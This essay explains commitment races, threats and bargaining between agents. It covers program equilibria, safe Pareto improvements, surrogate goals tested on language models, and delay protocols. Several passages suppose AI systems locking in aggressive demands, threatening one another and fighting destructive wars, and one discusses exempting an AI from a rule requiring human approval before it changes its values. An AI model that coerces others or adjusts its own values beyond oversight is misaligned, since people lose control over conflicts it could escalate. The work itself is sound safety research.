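At an acceptance rate of 60%, just under the 62.5% that Yudkowsky's rule allows, the policy fails to deter Bob if he thinks that even one agent in sixteen is a pushover. This mild version wastes little when threats occur, but it deters only people who are almost sure that they will meet it. Harsher versions deter more people but leave the responder with less when deterrence fails. Yudkowsky noted a related problem in 2013, writing that the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents do not tempt everyone else to change their idea of fairness.

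If it were widely known that most agents follow the policy, this would therefore achieve much of what Samin wants. Bob would have little reason to commit if he thought pushovers were rare, and a reputation for steep penalties would discourage him even if pushovers were fairly common. But in a commitment race, agents gain by committing before they learn such things, and if Bob started with the wrong estimate, he might avoid correcting it for fear of losing his advantage.

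DiGiovanni also questioned whether functional decision theory, on its standard definition, requires an agent never to give in to threats. A reader of Samin's essay had raised a related puzzle. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you swerve, because refusing would not make boulders any less likely to roll at you. Other agents could therefore gain by making themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that an LDT agent swerves for natural boulders but not for ones somebody created to make it swerve. This requires the agent to tell the two apart, and the agent still gets hit if a boulder's maker wrongly expected it to swerve.

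Parfit described such a collision in 1984. Two people live on an island, and one has made himself certain to carry out his threats. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The victim ends his slavery by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. Then the first man momentarily forgets about this change and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, and the explosion kills them both. The first man had once known about the change, whereas a Bob who committed early may never have had the chance to learn of such a change.

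## What conditional commitments can buy

A fair-demand policy offers little protection against someone who committed before learning of it. A conditional commitment might do better, because the action it requires depends on what the other party has committed to. Computer programs are the clearest examples, since one program can read another's code and base its move on it.

### Programs that read each other

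Causal agents who rewrite themselves in separate rooms defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither can influence the other's move. Suppose instead that the two players, Ann and Ben, each submit a program that receives the text of the other program and then makes its player's move. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz built a general theory on the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

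If Ben has handed in this program, Ann gets 3 points by handing in the same one. Any other program gets her at most 1 point, because Ben's will defect. She doesn't need to be sure that Ben has handed it in. If he hands in the matching program with probability w and otherwise one that always defects, the matching program is worth 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w to her and always defecting is worth 1, so the matching program is better whenever w is above zero.

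This calculation uses only CDT. Ann treats Ben's choice of program as fixed, as she treats the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. But she can affect the move his program makes, because it reads hers first. The extra 2w points are a causal benefit of committing, and she can expect them even if she thinks Ben reasons nothing like her.

McAfee's program is fragile because both programs defect if Ben's version contains an extra space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that avoids this problem. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

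Two such programs cooperate with each other. One can prove from their text that if there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system proves that a statement is true if provable, it also proves the statement itself. So a proof that both programs cooperate exists, and both find it if they search long enough. They can do so even if their code differs. A program of this kind never cooperates with a defector unless its proof system is unsound. It also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, getting 3 points when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. The paper also describes a more prudent version that defects against them.

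*Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) uses simulation instead of proof. Its program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the resulting move. Without that 5% chance, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With it, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points against this one, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

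All three versions require the players to see each other's programs and trust that those programs will run. Two LDT agents who think their decisions are closely linked can cooperate without either condition. But a causal decision theorist can also solve the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players can inspect each other's programs.

### Many stable agreements

Bargaining is harder, because conditional commitments can support many different agreements. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues considered two players who can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. They showed that for any pair of average payoffs the players could reach by randomising together, some pair of conditional commitments achieves those payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure against a hostile opponent.

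In Chicken, a driver can always secure 1 point by swerving, so every division of the six points from 5 and 1 to 1 and 5 can be stable. Suppose Ann wants 4 points on average and offers Ben 2. Her program proposes a lottery in which she dares and he swerves with probability 3/4, and they switch roles with probability 1/4. If Ben's program doesn't agree to this lottery, hers dares. Ben would then get at most 1 point, so he does best to accept. But he could equally well have written the mirror image of her program, and then she would do best to accept 2. If they both submit these programs, neither program agrees to the other's lottery, so both dare and they crash.

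The Prisoner's Dilemma also becomes a bargaining problem once the players can commit to lotteries, and it is no easier. Ann could hold out for up to about 4.3 points, leaving Ben 1, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The theorem shows which agreements could last if both players expected them, but it doesn't give the players a reason to expect the same one.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how such programs can fail. In its example, two AI assistants who prefer different times are arranging a meeting. Each thinks the other has probably submitted a program that asks for its own preferred time but gives way to anyone who always insists. The best reply to that program is to always insist, so both assistants do, and the meeting never takes place.

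### Renegotiating two demands of 60%

Parties that may fail to agree on a split can still try to make failure less harmful. DiGiovanni recommends doing this with safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which leave all parties at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in work on people who have agents bargain on their behalf. DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes the idea as reducing the harm from conflict while bargaining as if that harm were unchanged.

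In the agenda's opening example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each learns of the other's choice only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand. If one promised to withdraw in case of a clash, that would only encourage the other system to make a high demand, as it does in Chicken.

To put numbers on this, suppose Ann and Ben can each demand 60% or settle for 40%. If both settle, they get 50% each. If both demand 60%, they fight and end up with 10% each. Now suppose Ann hands in a *renegotiation program*, which works as follows:

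1. It reads Ben's program. If that is not a renegotiation program, it demands 60% and fights if Ben refuses.
2. If Ben's is also a renegotiation program, it works out what the two original demands would lead to.
3. If they would lead to a fight, it compares its own fallback with Ben's. Ann's fallback is that each side takes 40% and nobody uses the remaining 20%.
4. If the fallbacks match, it carries out Ann's part. If they don't, it fights.

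| Ben's program | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Settles for 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Demands 60% and never renegotiates | 10% | 10% |
| Demands 60% and has the same fallback | 40% | 40% |
| Demands 60% and has a different fallback | 10% | 10% |

Ann's result differs from what she would have got by simply demanding 60% only in the third row, where both sides gain 30 points. The programs don't determine who deserved 60%. Each party gets what it would have received by giving in, and they waste a fifth of the resource.

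Other fallbacks avoid different amounts of destruction. The agents could simulate the war and honour the result, so that the winner takes everything without any destruction. If each has an even chance of winning, each gets 50% on average. At the other extreme, the Center gives an example in which one agent demands 50% and another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Their renegotiation programs agree only to struggle for control without the device.

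### How far the guarantee reaches

Ann and Ben still have to choose the same fallback. If Ann's fallback gives her 55% and Ben 40%, while Ben's gives him 55% and Ann 40%, they fight. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with programs that each specify a set of outcomes to accept in place of a fight. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

Ann can safely accept every outcome that gives Ben exactly 40% and gives her between 40% and 60%. Ben gets no more from any of these than he would by giving in, so her offer gives him no reason to bargain harder. If Ben accepts the mirror-image set, the only overlap is 40% each, and they avoid the fight. Ann's program can also adjust its set after reading Ben's. Otherwise, if she added 40% each to her set, the rule could select it even when Ben would have accepted an outcome that was better for her.

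The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, players always have programs of this kind that they like at least as well as their original ones and that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. Here that minimum is 40%, and in Chicken it is the one point a driver gets by swerving while the other goes straight. The Center summarizes the result as nobody doing worse than if they had fully conceded to the other's demands.

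How much protection this gives depends on what a player gets after conceding fully. If Ann and Ben could agree on any split, one efficient outcome would give Ann nothing, so the guarantee would be 0%. That wouldn't help if war left each with 10%, but it would help if war also destroyed things they already owned, making it worse than getting 0%. The paper also shows that no stronger guarantee of this kind is possible, since players can have beliefs that lead them to refuse anything better.

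The players in this model choose their programs independently, and each maximises expected utility given its beliefs about which program the other will submit. A causal decision theorist can do this as well as anyone else. The other assumptions are more demanding. The programs must read each other accurately and recognise each other's structure, and players who are otherwise indifferent must prefer accepting more outcomes to accepting fewer.

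Each player must also be certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If Ben's program doesn't renegotiate, it must treat Ann's new program exactly as it would have treated her old one. If it does renegotiate, it may respond to the outcomes she has added only by adding some of the same outcomes to its own set. The paper defends this by arguing that she has offered Ben nothing better than he would get by giving in, so he has no reason to take anything away from her. That is plausible if Ben looks closely at what she offers. The Center's agenda points out that he might instead use a crude rule, such as bargaining harder with anyone who renegotiates at all, because he fears that more detailed information would let others exploit him.

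The agenda also reports a fault in the paper's algorithm, which offers the fallback to any program of the same general type, even one that has become more aggressive. A counterpart therefore risks little by demanding more. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would fix this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

### Deflecting threats

Surrogate goals make conflict less harmful by changing what an agent cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

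*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent leaves the local market. Bob has told the agent to mind Alice burning $100 just as much as her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob's business suffers no harm.

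Alice has to believe that the agent responds to both threats alike. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the threat to burn money, so Bob may want the agent to be slightly more responsive to it. This change doesn't make Alice worse off, whereas a commitment by Bob to ignore all threats would.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this way, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Instructing a model to treat the two alike worked poorly. Further training worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and answers the translation in a fresh session that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which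 is now several years old. They show that one can build such an agent, but not that a threatener would trust it.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Renegotiation programs and surrogate goals both require one party to see how the other makes decisions. Governments can rarely show this, and people can't show it at all. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that need only an observer who can see what the parties eventually do. A court could enforce such a commitment, or a party could stake its reputation on it.

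Their main example is a dispute between two countries over a newly ice-free seaway. Each can assert its claim by sending its navy or by making an announcement, and if both send their navies, they fight. They agree to play a "token game" instead. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, they reveal the papers together, and they then do what a table drawn up in advance prescribes. The table uses arrangements the countries would not have reached on their own, such as letting one of them take the whole seaway with some probability. It raises a payoff of 0 to 2 and a payoff of 2 to 3.2, leaves the highest payoff of 5 unchanged, and makes war less bad. Because the token game has the same structure as the original dispute, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries will play it in the same way. Each country then does at least as well as it would have without the token game,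 whatever the two choose.

This cannot help Ann and Ben. A token game that preserves the original game's structure can only rescale each player's payoffs and add a constant to them. If two of the outcomes the players might reach by default are efficient, neither can be improved for one player without making the other worse off, so the payoffs in both must stay the same. A change of this kind that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, including those from a fight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this to prove that no such token game improves a two-player game with two or more such outcomes. Ann and Ben have the 60–40 split and its reverse, and the drivers in Chicken have the two outcomes in which only one of them swerves.

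The parties can do much more if each can credibly reveal what it would have done by default. They can then promise to change only the bad outcomes. Ann and Ben would keep a 60–40 split if their original choices led to one, and would replace a fight with 40% each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if everyone can reveal their default and make such a joint promise, an SPI exists whenever some default outcome is inefficient. Their example of a default that can be revealed is a player's plan to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper, which anyone could look up later. Few bargainers have a default that is so easy to check. In the cases that matter most here, the parties need to know both what each of them does and what would have happened otherwise.

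### Higher demands and refusals to take part

An SPI improves on whatever strategies the parties bring to it, but expecting an SPI may lead them to choose different strategies. Let s be the probability that Ben settles for 40%. Without a fallback, demanding 60% is worth 60s + 10(1 − s) to Ann and settling is worth 50s + 40(1 − s), so demanding is better only if s exceeds three quarters. With a fallback of 40% each, demanding is worth 60s + 40(1 − s), which is better than settling if there is any chance that Ben settles.

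If Ann and Ben each think the other has an even chance of settling, both would settle without the fallback and get 50%. With it, both demand 60% and get 40%. The fallback leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, although it is still a safe improvement on the demands they made. A fallback of 25% each would make demanding less tempting, since demanding would be better only if s exceeded 0.6, but it would also give them less if they clashed. The simulated war makes demanding even more tempting because it is worth 50% on average, so Ann would rather "fight" than settle for 40%.

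Ben may foresee this and refuse to take part, as Clippy might with Friendly. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might reassure him. One is *participation independence*, which means that Ann's demand is the same whether or not Ben takes part. Friendly could make this kind of promise. Ben then loses nothing by joining, and gains 30 points if they clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues' model meets this condition automatically, because the players choose their programs independently and Ann's program keeps its original demand if Ben's doesn't renegotiate.

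*Foreknowledge independence* is stricter. It requires Ann to make the demand she would have made if she had known in advance that Ben would not take part. When she thinks there is an even chance that Ben will settle, she meets the first condition but fails the second, because she demands 60% only because she expects a fallback. If Ben has no renegotiation program and also demands 60%, they fight. Without that expectation, she would have settled and avoided the fight.

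Ben could exploit this by visibly ruling out renegotiation before Ann chose. That could make her go back to settling, and he could then take 60% for himself. But if she had already committed to 60%, his refusal would leave them both with 10%. So refusing to renegotiate is another commitment that each side may hurry to make. The Center treats it as an open question whether agents need to meet the stricter condition. It also says that unpublished work suggests the 2024 result may survive when one party commits before the other, but that this needs checking.

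### Commitments made too early

Some early commitments make an SPI impossible. An agent that has bound itself to fight over any refusal cannot use a fallback. The Center gives a less obvious example, in which developers, as a precaution, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for surrogate goals when no human is available would prevent this.

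The order of commitments may also matter. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, it still cares about the threats it will face when it makes that decision. If its owner fixes the demands first, knowing that threats will soon be harmless, the owner has little reason to keep the demands moderate.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects capable AI systems to use SPIs by default, though not with overwhelming probability. It has started testing whether current models make commitments that would rule out SPIs. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the initial tests, and DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) has since described how he would extend them.

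A compulsory delay before commitments take effect might relieve some of the pressure to hurry. Under one proposed protocol, agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or a register kept by an international body. Each commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, after which its maker must confirm or withdraw it. Agents encrypt these final decisions so that nobody can see them early. Only the agent that published later may make its final decision depend on the other's.

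Suppose Ann publishes a commitment to dare one second before Ben publishes his. During the delay, both see that they are about to crash. Ben can now submit the decision "withdraw if Ann confirms". Ann confirms and Ben swerves, so she gets 5 points and he gets 1. They can also use the delay to look for a better arrangement, such as Ben paying Ann a little and both stopping.

The protocol still rewards whoever publishes first, so agents still have a reason to race at the start. Ben could also confirm his own commitment regardless, hoping to frighten Ann or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. And an agent that wants to bind itself at once can do so outside the system, though the other participants could discourage this by penalizing it. The proposal describes getting everyone to adopt the protocol as the hardest part.

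*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, argued that agents don't need to hurry, because an agent only has to commit before it examines the other side's commitment, and it can choose when to examine it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The post therefore recommended that each agent think carefully without looking at the other, then commit to claiming a roughly fair share and to a measured punishment if the two claims total more than 100%. For example, if both claim 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%.

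In April 2025, the author added a note giving the solution a 75% chance of working. The doubt was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other too accurately. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose some agents have turned themselves into "rocks", which make a demand and cannot respond to anything. An agent could add an exception to its commitment: it will yield to a rock that became one without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since it saves the agent from a fight and cannot have encouraged the rock. But if agents generally add the exception, those who turn themselves into rocks early and without thinking do better, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first.

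A commenter replied, much as Samin did about boulders, that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If many unfair bargainers disguised themselves as rocks, others would grow suspicious of all rocks and stop yielding. The author thought this account might be better than the original, but was less certain that it led to fair outcomes. This account requires the refusal to influence agents who may be too simple to predict it.

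The author now claims only that the scheme can keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster. Larger overlaps still cause large losses. If both sides claim 60%, the same punishments leave each with 20%, and if both claim two thirds or more, each gets nothing.
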